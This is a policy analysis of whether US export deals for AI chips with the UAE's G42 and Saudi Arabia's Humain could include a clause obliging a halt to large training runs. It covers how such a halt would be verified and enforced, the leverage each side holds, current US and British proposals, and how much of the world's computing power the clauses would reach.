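In a training halt, location checks could help inspectors notice if G42 moved chips from a declared site to a secret one. A ping accurate to hundreds of kilometres would miss a move across Abu Dhabi, so inspectors would still need to count the chips. The audits could be more useful, because they would give inspectors a reason to enter the building before any dispute about training. But Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which may not be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could switch to permitted work before the inspectors came.

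Location checks would not show what a chip was computing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region and would not create a kill switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that chipmakers could use to restrict where a chip works. But a lock that disabled smuggled chips would not stop G42 from training a forbidden model in the approved building. To stop that run remotely, Washington would need a kill switch that could withdraw permission from chips that had not moved.

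### Which refusals could Washington stop in time?

Washington could probably stop a training run within days if an American company operated the site, the halt law covered the company's work abroad, and the host government did not intervene. If G42 or Humain continued a run against its own government's wishes, that government could end it just as quickly by cutting the power. But the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and the Saudi crown prince chairs Humain, so if either company refused to halt, it would probably have its government's approval.

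Cutting off new chips would take years to wear down a Gulf government that kept its existing clusters running. The government could not build the much larger clusters it had planned, and its old ones would gradually fail or become outdated. The threat of a cutoff might persuade it to halt much sooner, particularly while most of its chips were still on order. G42 has already removed Chinese equipment to keep its access to American technology. But Washington could not count on the government changing its mind within 33 days.

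The United States has no peaceful measure that would reliably prevent a Gulf company from completing a single run of 10^26 FLOP on 35,000 chips it already owned and operated, unless the company's government changed its mind. Even if the United States imposed every penalty on the first day, the run could still finish. The run would take at least a year, giving sanctions and diplomacy more time to work, only if the company had no more than about 3,200 GB300s.

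## Would Washington ask for a halt clause, and would the Gulf states accept one?

The Trump administration probably won't ask for a halt clause, since it treats AI as a race and opposes international limits on it. A later president might ask, or Congress might insist. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably refuse a clause that Washington could trigger alone. They might accept one that also halted training by American companies, if they got enough in return. No official from either Gulf country appears to have discussed the idea in public, so any forecast has to be based on what the two governments want from the chips and how they have answered similar requests.

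### What Washington wants

Chavez identifies several American aims in the Gulf deals. Washington wants Gulf data centres to run on American rather than Chinese technology, and it wants export sales and Gulf money for American AI companies. The deals could also help the United States influence international AI rules by building its safeguards into other countries' infrastructure. A halt clause would be one way to influence those rules, but it would not increase sales and might reduce them.

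The July 2026 easing had a military motive too. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after Operation Epic Fury began. They pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016. Abu Dhabi may well see its new status as a reward for help it has already given, and a later condition on training as an attempt to take back part of that reward.

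At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A week later, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

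Even a president who wants to win the AI race has a reason to want a halt clause, though. If the United States stopped its largest training runs, it would not want G42 or Humain to use American chips to overtake American companies. According to Just Security, an unnamed official told reporters in 2025 that the world's most powerful training site in 2029 could be in the UAE. A clause that took effect only once the United States had limited its own training would not burden American companies before then.

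Some Republicans also want lasting control over exported chips. A 2026 bill from Senator Jim Banks of Indiana would speed up AI exports to allies by trusted American companies while keeping ownership, oversight and "strategic leverage" permanently with the United States, according to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026). The bill's summary doesn't mention a halt, but a senator who wants lasting control over exported chips might support a halt clause even without wanting a halt.

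Trump would have trouble explaining the request, because by asking Abu Dhabi to prepare for a halt, he would admit that the United States might agree to one.

Washington may also lose leverage by waiting. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought its leverage over the Gulf was probably the greatest it would have for years. Washington has since given up part of it by letting G42 buy chips without licences. A president who took office in January 2029 and wanted the clause might be asking a country that already had most of the chips it needed.

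### Do any current proposals contain a halt?

The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no halt clause. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on the most advanced models: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord doesn't limit the size of training runs. It also doesn't cover chip buyers, although Nvidia signed it. OpenAI and xAI signed too, and their promises presumably apply to models they train in the Gulf, but G42 and Humain have made no such promises.

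Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for something stricter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, called the accord only "a start".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also require that department to work with the State Department on international agreements, according to Roll Call. Its export control policy is closely related to the Gulf deals but does not mention them.

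The bill's ban would be hard to apply through a halt clause because it defines prohibited AI systems by their capabilities, including systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. G42 could calculate the FLOP in a training run beforehand, but it could not know for certain what the finished model would be able to do. BIS would have to translate the American pause into a compute limit before a Gulf company could follow it.

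The bill also covers "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have such traits. If so, the bill might restrict existing models in the United States, but a halt clause limited to training would let Gulf companies keep serving them.

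In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but to enact it they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Reason reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress.

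A halt clause could help the bill's sponsors answer one objection. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Two heads of AI companies have been more sympathetic to a pause, but they also want others to take part. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing, and a month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Neither mentioned chip buyers in these remarks. But Gulf companies with hundreds of thousands of chips would have to pause too for that condition to be met, and a clause in their chip deals would be evidence that they would do so.

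The export ban in Sanders' earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would affect chip recipients most directly, though it would cut off their chip supply rather than halt their training. In the text published by the U.S. Congress, the ban starts on the day the bill becomes law. To be exempt, a country would need laws that provide for union jobs at data centres and let local communities reject new sites, among other safeguards. Saudi Arabia and the UAE don't allow independent trade unions, so both would probably lose their supply at once.

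Britain's proposal is more modest. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. His central principle, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always retain control over AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's terms. A rule that people must be able to stop a system would not oblige anyone to stop it when governments ask.

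The reasoning behind the Compact could support stronger measures. Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took this finding seriously might well want to delay those systems. Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20, which works by consensus, so it could help write the Compact or block it. The UAE is not a member and would need an invitation to take part.

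| Initiative | Does it contain a halt? | Does it cover chip recipients? | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | No | Signed, voluntary | Mascellino |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, a ban and a temporary pause | Only through a general policy on export controls | Not law | Cappelletti; Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | It stops construction, not training | Yes, by ending supply to countries without comparable laws | Not law | U.S. Congress |
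| Manchester Compact | No, but it would require the ability to intervene | Not in public descriptions | Proposed for 2027 | EconoTimes |
| Statements by Hassabis and Amodei | They support a pause or slowdown if others join | No | Personal positions | Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders |

Some people in Washington also want a smaller step that would help. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". If American and Chinese officials worked out how to inspect each other's data centres, they would have most of what they needed to inspect one in Abu Dhabi.

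### What would the Gulf states gain and lose?

The UAE values its reputation as a safe place for American technology. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the July upgrade as confirmation of "decades of deep and dependable" cooperation. UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba on the UAE's Landmark US Export Control Upgrade* (2026) says that no other Arab country has this status and that it should lead to more work on semiconductors, quantum computing, space and nuclear energy. The ambassador also cited America's willingness to trust the UAE with nuclear technology. The UAE earned some of that trust by giving up uranium enrichment, and its leaders could present a halt clause in the same way.

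The clause would cost little if a halt never came. Suppose G42 normally trained models on 20,000 of its 35,000 approved chips and a halt left all 20,000 idle. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs $2.31 an hour to own and operate, so G42 would lose about $405 million a year. If Emirati officials expected a one-in-ten chance of a five-year halt, the expected cost of signing would be about $200 million. By comparison, experts told the *Wall Street Journal* that the July change in chip access could be worth billions.

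This sum overstates the cost in one way, because G42 could use most of the idle chips to serve existing models. But the cost grows with the number of chips. If the full 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster used the same share of its chips for training, a halt could idle chips costing about $5.5 billion a year. Accepting the clause would therefore cost the UAE least while most of its chips were still on order.

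A bigger obstacle than money is probably that both governments want AI they control themselves. Chavez describes the Humain clusters as the clearest case of this, and reports that the company hopes to handle 7% of the world's AI work by 2030. A halt would still allow much of that work, such as answering users' questions, but would interfere more with the Saudi plan to train national models, at least if those models exceeded the limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that chips alone will let Gulf countries compete with the leading developers, because many of the buyers lack enough skilled people. If they are right, a high limit might not stop any Gulf training run for several years.

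The UAE has also shown that it will leave a deal to protect its sovereignty, as when it suspended the F-35 talks. But sovereignty may matter less in G42's case. Emirati officials have indicated that the company plans to become American, with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post. A government willing to give up majority ownership of its leading AI company has already accepted more foreign influence than a halt clause would bring. It might also want to keep a second company fully Emirati, in which case the clause would need to cover that company too.

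China gives both countries a limited alternative to American chips. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned in 2024 that overprotective American terms could drive Gulf states to adversaries' suppliers. Chavez adds that Huawei and Alibaba can win business by offering simpler terms while Washington is still deciding. China was producing too few chips in 2025 to replace American supply on the planned scale, but a threat to switch can be useful in a negotiation without being fully credible. The threat would lose most of its force if China had joined the halt, because Beijing would not want its chips used for training runs that Chinese companies had given up.

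Saudi Arabia and the UAE would both rather not choose between the United States and China. China is one of their largest trading partners, and much of the money they have promised to invest in the United States comes from oil sales to China, as Just Security notes. A clause that Washington and Beijing both supported would suit them better than a purely American one.

### Would only the Gulf stop?

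A Gulf negotiator's most obvious objection is that the clause means nothing unless the United States halts as well. Requiring binding limits in both the United States and China before the clause applies would meet this objection, but the clause could then take effect only if the United States halted, which looks unlikely while Trump is president. Washington would still have a reason to ask for the clause, because a halt might come quickly, for instance after a serious accident, and governments would then have little time to bargain with every country that had large numbers of chips.

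The fear of commercial abuse is harder to answer, because companies already influence these deals. Just Security describes the AI companies as powerful diplomatic actors and reports that Elon Musk opposed the 2025 UAE deal because he thought it favoured OpenAI over rivals including xAI. An Emirati official could easily imagine an American company lobbying for a limit just above its own next model and just below G42's. Applying the same limit to everyone would prevent open discrimination, but the limit could still suit the companies with the largest existing models.

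The Gulf states would regard the limit as fair only if they had a say in setting it or some share in the advantage it gave the leaders.

### Who has leverage over whom?

Gulf investment could make Washington reluctant to ask for the clause or enforce it. Chavez warns that these partnerships may "invert leverage". American AI companies might avoid positions that could cost them Gulf money, and foreign capital could influence US policy and export decisions.

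Emirati investment in the United States is large enough that a president who asked for a halt clause would face objections from the companies and U.S. states expecting some of the money. UAE Perspectives puts existing investment at more than $1 trillion, with another $1.4 trillion planned under an investment and technology framework, and reports that trade with the UAE supported nearly 206,000 American jobs in 2025.

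Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are sceptical of such totals, which often include projects that were already under way and others that never happen. Investment also gives the host country influence. A fund that has built data centres in Texas or Ohio can refuse to build more, but it can't move the existing ones, and American law would apply to them during a halt. Each side's leverage therefore lies mostly in what it has promised but not yet delivered, which is investment for the UAE and chips for Washington.

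Some members of Congress have also raised concerns about financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who controls G42. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said in July that the easing might be a "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post. The new Democratic majorities will probably examine the Gulf deals more closely, and might demand new conditions. Their main concerns so far have been security and corruption, so someone would have to argue separately for a halt clause.

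Congress could protect the clause from later bargaining by writing it into law. The president could then drop it in return for investment or military help only if the law included a waiver. Congress usually includes one, and Trump used such a waiver for the Saudi nuclear agreement.

### Could asking do harm?

A request for a halt clause could put existing security terms at risk. G42's safeguards are probably mostly voluntary now. If BIS would renew G42's approval only with the clause and G42 refused, Washington would have to back down or cut off a company that was still keeping Chinese customers away. Either outcome could leave the chips less secure than they are now.

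A halt clause would also compete with Washington's other requests. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say restricting Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries should be a top priority, and they also mention limits on Huawei's networks. Either would benefit Washington soon, while a halt clause might never do so. An official who could make only two or three demands would probably leave the halt clause out.

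Negotiators could reduce both risks by putting the clause in a separate document, so that a refusal would not affect the terms on diversion. They could also start with record-keeping. A register of large training runs would help American officials find hidden Chinese customers today, and asking G42 to share the computing records it already plans to keep would be a much smaller demand than asking it to stop training.

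### What could Washington offer?

The Gulf states would accept a halt clause only if it imposed **equal duties**, with the same limit applying to American companies at home and in the Gulf. The UAE would also want a way to check compliance. It could use its matching investments in American data centres, since investors can often negotiate access to a project's records. Emirati inspectors could then examine the registers of the American sites their government had paid for, as American inspectors would with the register in Abu Dhabi. American companies would resist this, mainly to protect trade secrets, but Washington would be asking G42 to accept the same intrusion.

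Cash compensation looks much less likely. Covering the full cost of 20,000 idle chips for five years would take about $2 billion, and few members of Congress would vote to pay it to a company linked to one of the world's richest governments. American agencies or universities could instead rent the idle chips for permitted work such as weather forecasting or drug research, which would be easier to defend because they would get something for the money.

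Guaranteed supply after a halt would matter more to the Gulf than payment during it. After five years, chips bought in 2026 would be well behind the newest ones, and American companies could restart with better equipment. Washington could promise G42 and Humain the same priority as American buyers. But a later Congress could break that promise, as India found when the United States changed the terms of its nuclear fuel supply. Prepaid orders, with a refund and a penalty if BIS blocked delivery, would give the recipient some protection under a commercial contract.

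The easiest useful offer might be access to the leading American models, which newcomers could not match during a halt. If OpenAI and Google agreed to run their best existing models in Gulf data centres, on the terms they gave customers at home, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would share in that advantage. The companies would earn money, and the idle training chips could be used to run the models. But the companies would have to send valuable model weights to the Gulf, so the arrangement would work only where security was good enough to prevent theft.

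Washington could combine these offers with approvals it will have to consider anyway. G42 needs its licence-free access renewed in April 2027, and could get a longer term in exchange for accepting the clause. Saudi Arabia has more to gain from an upgrade like the UAE's, since Humain still needs licences for most of the chips it plans to buy. Saudi Arabia might prefer to wait for easier terms, as it did over nuclear inspections, but it would have less reason to wait if the UAE had already signed and was receiving its chips.

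## Could the Gulf terms be used in other countries?

The United States could put the same halt clause into chip deals with many other countries, and it would probably need to, because clauses in the Gulf alone would cover only about 1% of the world's AI computing power, based on late-2026 figures. Since 2024, Washington has tried five times to set chip terms for more than one country at once. A halt clause could have been included in any of the five, including the two that Washington abandoned.

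### A general rule or a series of deals

BIS could write one standard clause into the Export Administration Regulations for every buyer that needs permission. In January 2026, it published a single list of conditions for all exporters of certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). For example, a qualified outside laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. BIS could add a duty to observe a training halt to such a list, and no buyer could negotiate a softer version.

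Washington could instead negotiate with each country separately, starting from a text that the UAE or Saudi Arabia had already accepted. US nuclear cooperation agreements, known as 123 agreements, work partly like this. Congress set minimum terms for all of them, and Washington negotiates the rest with each partner.

A general rule would be quicker and would prevent complaints about unequal treatment, but a single decision could end it everywhere. Separate deals would take years to negotiate, and some countries would hold out for better terms, but the deals would be harder to undo. To cancel 20 agreements, a president would have to deal with 20 governments, some of which might want to keep what they had received in return.

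### Where a halt clause could have gone

The first attempt was the Data Center Validated End User programme of October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the bureau's advance approval of foreign buyers to data centres, to build "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), one general authorisation would replace many individual licences.

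To qualify, a data-centre company needs a record of meeting security standards for buildings, computer systems and staff, or a credible plan to meet them. It also needs a record of obeying US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. The version of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 also requires the company, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no ties to the foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts. BIS could add a promise to observe a training halt to these requirements.

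The programme also provided for assurances from the host government, so BIS could have asked a company and the host government for matching promises in one procedure. That would have addressed a weakness of the Gulf deals, in which G42 made specific promises and the UAE made vague ones. But a duty to halt training, if written into a company's approval, would probably have ended if BIS later stopped requiring a licence for the company's chips, because the programme's other conditions end that way.

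The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have reached many more countries. Covington explains that it imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the most advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe exceptions for 18 allies and partners, for companies developing, making or storing chips, and for small purchases. Among validated data-centre companies, American and some allied ones could get a single approval to build in many countries, while others needed approval for each country.

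The Diffusion Rule was the only one of the five attempts that required close allies to get permission for ordinary purchases. Because BIS can attach terms to a license exception, the rule offered a way to ask even Japan or Britain for a promise to halt training.

The rule also limited most countries outside the allied group to 790 million units of total processing performance each through 2027, not counting chips for validated companies and small orders. That is about 20,000 GB300s, fewer than either G42 or Humain may now buy. The Biden White House offered to double a country's cap if its government signed an arrangement on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A halt clause would have fitted well in that arrangement, because the government would have received a larger cap in return for accepting it.

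The exception for small purchases allowed a buyer 26.9 million units a year, or about 670 GB300s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would need almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP but only 17 days to complete one of 10^24 FLOP. BIS could therefore have exempted small buyers from a halt clause if its limit was around 10^26 FLOP, but not if it was around 10^24.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) used the size of a training run as a legal test. It added a control on the weights of certain advanced models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and that their developers had not released publicly. A halt clause would need the same kind of measurement, but it would apply before the training run was finished.

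The Trump administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. A worldwide halt clause would probably meet some of the same opposition, since many of those partners objected to needing US permission at all.

BIS promised a replacement. The Commerce Department's draft of early 2026 tied the largest orders, above 200,000 GB300s, to commitments from the host government. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. Those commitments could have included a promise to observe a later training halt, which a government would have had to make before its companies received the chips.

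However, the draft's threshold of 200,000 GB300s was far too high for a training halt. That many chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days, and G42 and Humain could each complete one in about a month with less than a fifth as many. A threshold of about 3,200 chips, which would need a year for the same run, would suit a halt much better, but it would also require many more governments to negotiate with Washington.

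In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rules, according to Morgan Lewis. BIS has since written rules for particular countries and uses.

Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of companies propose export packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans and guarantees. Morgan Lewis notes that the packages must comply with export controls and policies on end users.

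A halt clause could go into the conditions for choosing a package or into the loan agreement. A lender can stop paying out, or demand early repayment, if a borrower breaks its terms. The clause would bind only buyers that wanted the support. G42 and Humain can raise money without it, but a company in a poorer country might accept a halt clause in return for a cheap loan.

The fifth attempt, the interim final rule that BIS released in mid-November 2026, took effect on 19 November.

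| Attempt | Buyers covered | Place for a halt clause | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User programme, October 2024 | Approved data centres in countries that need licences | The company's approval and the host government's assurance | Still in the regulations in August; BIS amended that part in November |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Buyers worldwide, with exceptions | The terms of the exceptions, and arrangements for higher caps | Formally withdrawn |
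| Draft of early 2026 | Largest orders, above 200,000 GB300s | The host government's commitments | Withdrawn in March |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Buyers that want US-supported packages | Selection conditions and loan agreements | Available to exporters |
| Interim final rule, November 2026 | Five more countries, and data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies | Licence conditions, exemption terms or a further end-use rule | In force, and open for comment |

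### The November rule and Gulf sites

The November rule affects Gulf data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026) says in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this part of the rule restricts data centres in countries under a US arms embargo, but the Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to data centres "wherever located".

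BIS also requires exporters and data centres, including those in the Gulf, to check whether people in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. It reviews licence applications for such customers case by case, so it could approve some on condition that the site promises to observe a training halt. That condition would apply only to sites that asked for permission to serve Chinese companies.

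BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Wiley read the November rule as narrowing that position without abandoning it. BIS now regulates how some data centres anywhere in the world use US-controlled chips, and it did not need their host countries' agreement to do so.

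A similar rule on large training runs would apply in both Abu Dhabi and Tokyo, whether or not the first shipment needed a licence. It would be more open to challenge than the November restriction, because a halt would restrict companies that BIS had trusted with the chips. The November restriction concerns access by companies that already needed a licence to buy them. Morrison Foerster already consider some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

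BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE could therefore lose some of what it gained in July if it let its companies ignore the November restrictions. The US government could use the same penalties against a country that hosted forbidden training runs during a halt, though it would need to publish that policy first.

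BIS now also requires licences in five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Washington could therefore quickly reimpose a licence requirement, with a halt condition attached, on a country that can now buy chips freely.

American companies in the five countries are exempt from licensing if exporters report the shipments, and BIS could also ask for reports on large training runs. Local companies need licences, and BIS could include a halt clause in each one.

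The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Someone who wanted a halt clause could propose one in a comment, but BIS has said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The proposer would probably have to persuade those two bodies as well as BIS.

### What should the standard be?

The differences among the Gulf deals are part of the case for a common framework. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez argues that the United States should build an international framework from the Gulf deals instead of improvising each one. A standard framework would let a government know the conditions for getting American chips before negotiations began, and could shorten the negotiations.

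These arguments support standard security terms more clearly than a halt clause. A buyer can accept guards, customer checks and audits as ordinary costs. If Washington added an open-ended promise to halt training to the standard terms, negotiations could take longer, and countries that would have accepted the other terms might refuse the whole package. Washington could avoid this by making the halt clause optional and offering larger orders or faster approval to buyers that accept it.

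Morgan Lewis describes the UAE's July 2026 terms as a model made for one country, but thinks exporters should expect them to become "the template" for Gulf and other strategic partners.

Copying the template unchanged would make a halt harder to arrange, because BIS would have no licence in which to put a halt condition. BIS would give up that opportunity again in each case if it used the template for Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar. It could instead put the halt condition in the standard list entry, so that each company accepted it on joining.

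Other governments may resist a halt clause, since a Saudi or Qatari negotiator could reasonably ask why their country should accept one when the UAE had not. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) says it is unclear what the United States received for relaxing its controls. BIS could use the renewal of G42's approval in April 2027 to change the template before copying it for other countries.

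Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would go furthest. It would allow countries to import chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Belfield models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received access to peaceful nuclear technology.

If the agency's rules came to include a training halt, recipients would owe that duty to all the members, so a new American president could not release a recipient alone, as he or she could under separate Gulf clauses. But the United States would have to accept an international body's judgement about its own customers. Other countries in the supply chain would also need to cooperate, including Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and the Netherlands, where a company makes machines needed to produce them. An agency would take years to set up. As a first step, the supplier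 countries could agree to include the same halt clause in their export terms.

### Would other countries accept?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are unusual customers because each can pay for very large data centres and a member of the ruling family chairs the main AI company in each. US officials can therefore bargain with a few people who control the money, the land and the power supply. In Brazil or Indonesia they would have to deal with many private owners, and a promise about training might need the legislature's approval. A general rule would suit those countries better than a deal between leaders.

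Most other buyers could not match the UAE's investment in American data centres. They are less valuable partners for that reason, but Washington would also be less afraid of losing their money if it enforced a clause. Many of them depend on American cloud companies for computing, so a law covering those companies' foreign sites would reach a large share of the chips these buyers use, without any promise from the host country.

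The terms would be harder to apply to close allies. Japan, Germany and Britain can generally buy advanced chips without a licence, so BIS has no regular approval to which it could add a halt clause. It could start requiring licences for them, but it would have to justify this to governments that trust the United States with their defence. The Diffusion Rule drew protests even with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Allies could more easily join the halt and pass their own laws, in which case a clause would add little. If an ally refused, the United States could still impose an end-use rule, but this would considerably strain diplomatic relations.

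Export terms do not restrict training in the United States, where most of the leading developers work. Congress would have to restrict it. China has American chips, chips it makes itself and access to rented computing abroad. BIS could legally add a halt condition to the January 2026 terms for China, but Beijing would be very unlikely to let American officials enforce it, so the Chinese government would have to stop its own companies.

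A rival supplier could still weaken the clause before then. If every American sale came with a halt promise, Huawei could offer chips without one, although China was short of AI chips itself in 2025. A buyer that accepted would then have a large cluster not covered by the clause when the halt began, even if China had joined the halt. The United States and China could prevent this by agreeing to require the same promise from buyers of either country's chips.

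BIS's November rule makes it harder for new rivals to appear, because it leaves chip designers in countries that need licences with fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad. A Gulf company that designed its own AI chip would still need a factory to make it, and the best ones are in Taiwan.

### How much computing would the clauses reach?

The Gulf has an estimated share of about 1% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate combines approved chips, completed buildings and a rough world total, because no one has published a count of the Gulf's share.

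Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. A GB300 counts as about 2.5. The first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus can power about 94,000 GB300s, or 235,000 H100-equivalents. Humain's approved 35,000 GB300s add 87,500, and the chips that Microsoft has reported or received licences for in the UAE add about 26,000, which brings the total close to 350,000. This total leaves out Humain's AMD systems, for which there is no published figure, but it assumes that the Abu Dhabi buildings are full and that all the approved chips have arrived.

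Epoch AI put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would now be about 37.5 million, and the Gulf's share would be 0.9%. Even with no growth, the share would be only 2.3%.

The clauses would matter most in clusters that Gulf companies run themselves, because an American law could cover the rest. The 70,000 GB300s approved for G42 and Humain come to about 0.5% of the world total. A clause used everywhere outside the United States and China would cover much more. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI supercomputers it had identified and China had about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. That share is only a rough guide because many clusters were missing from the data.

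| Chips covered | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| G42's and Humain's approved GB300s | 175,000 | 0.5% in late 2026 |
| Known Gulf sites and approvals together | 350,000 | 0.9% in late 2026 |
| All countries except the United States and China | About 3.75 million | About 10%, if the 2025 split still holds |
| The full 5-gigawatt campus and Humain's 600,000 chips | About 7.4 million | 3% if complete by the end of 2028 |

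The last row assumes that the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that the Gulf sites use GB300s. Newer chips or faster construction would raise the Gulf's share. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about US policy and turmoil at Nvidia could give the region's technology companies an advantage. If American projects moved to the Gulf as a result, clauses in the Gulf deals would cover more computing.

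A small share of the world's chips can be enough to continue large-scale training during a halt. The 70,000 GB300s approved for G42 and Humain could complete about 22 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If operators of similar clusters in Malaysia, India or France had no duty to stop, a company that wanted to continue training could rent one of those clusters. The US government would therefore need to find every cluster of more than a few thousand advanced chips and ensure that a domestic law, a halt agreement or an export clause covered it.
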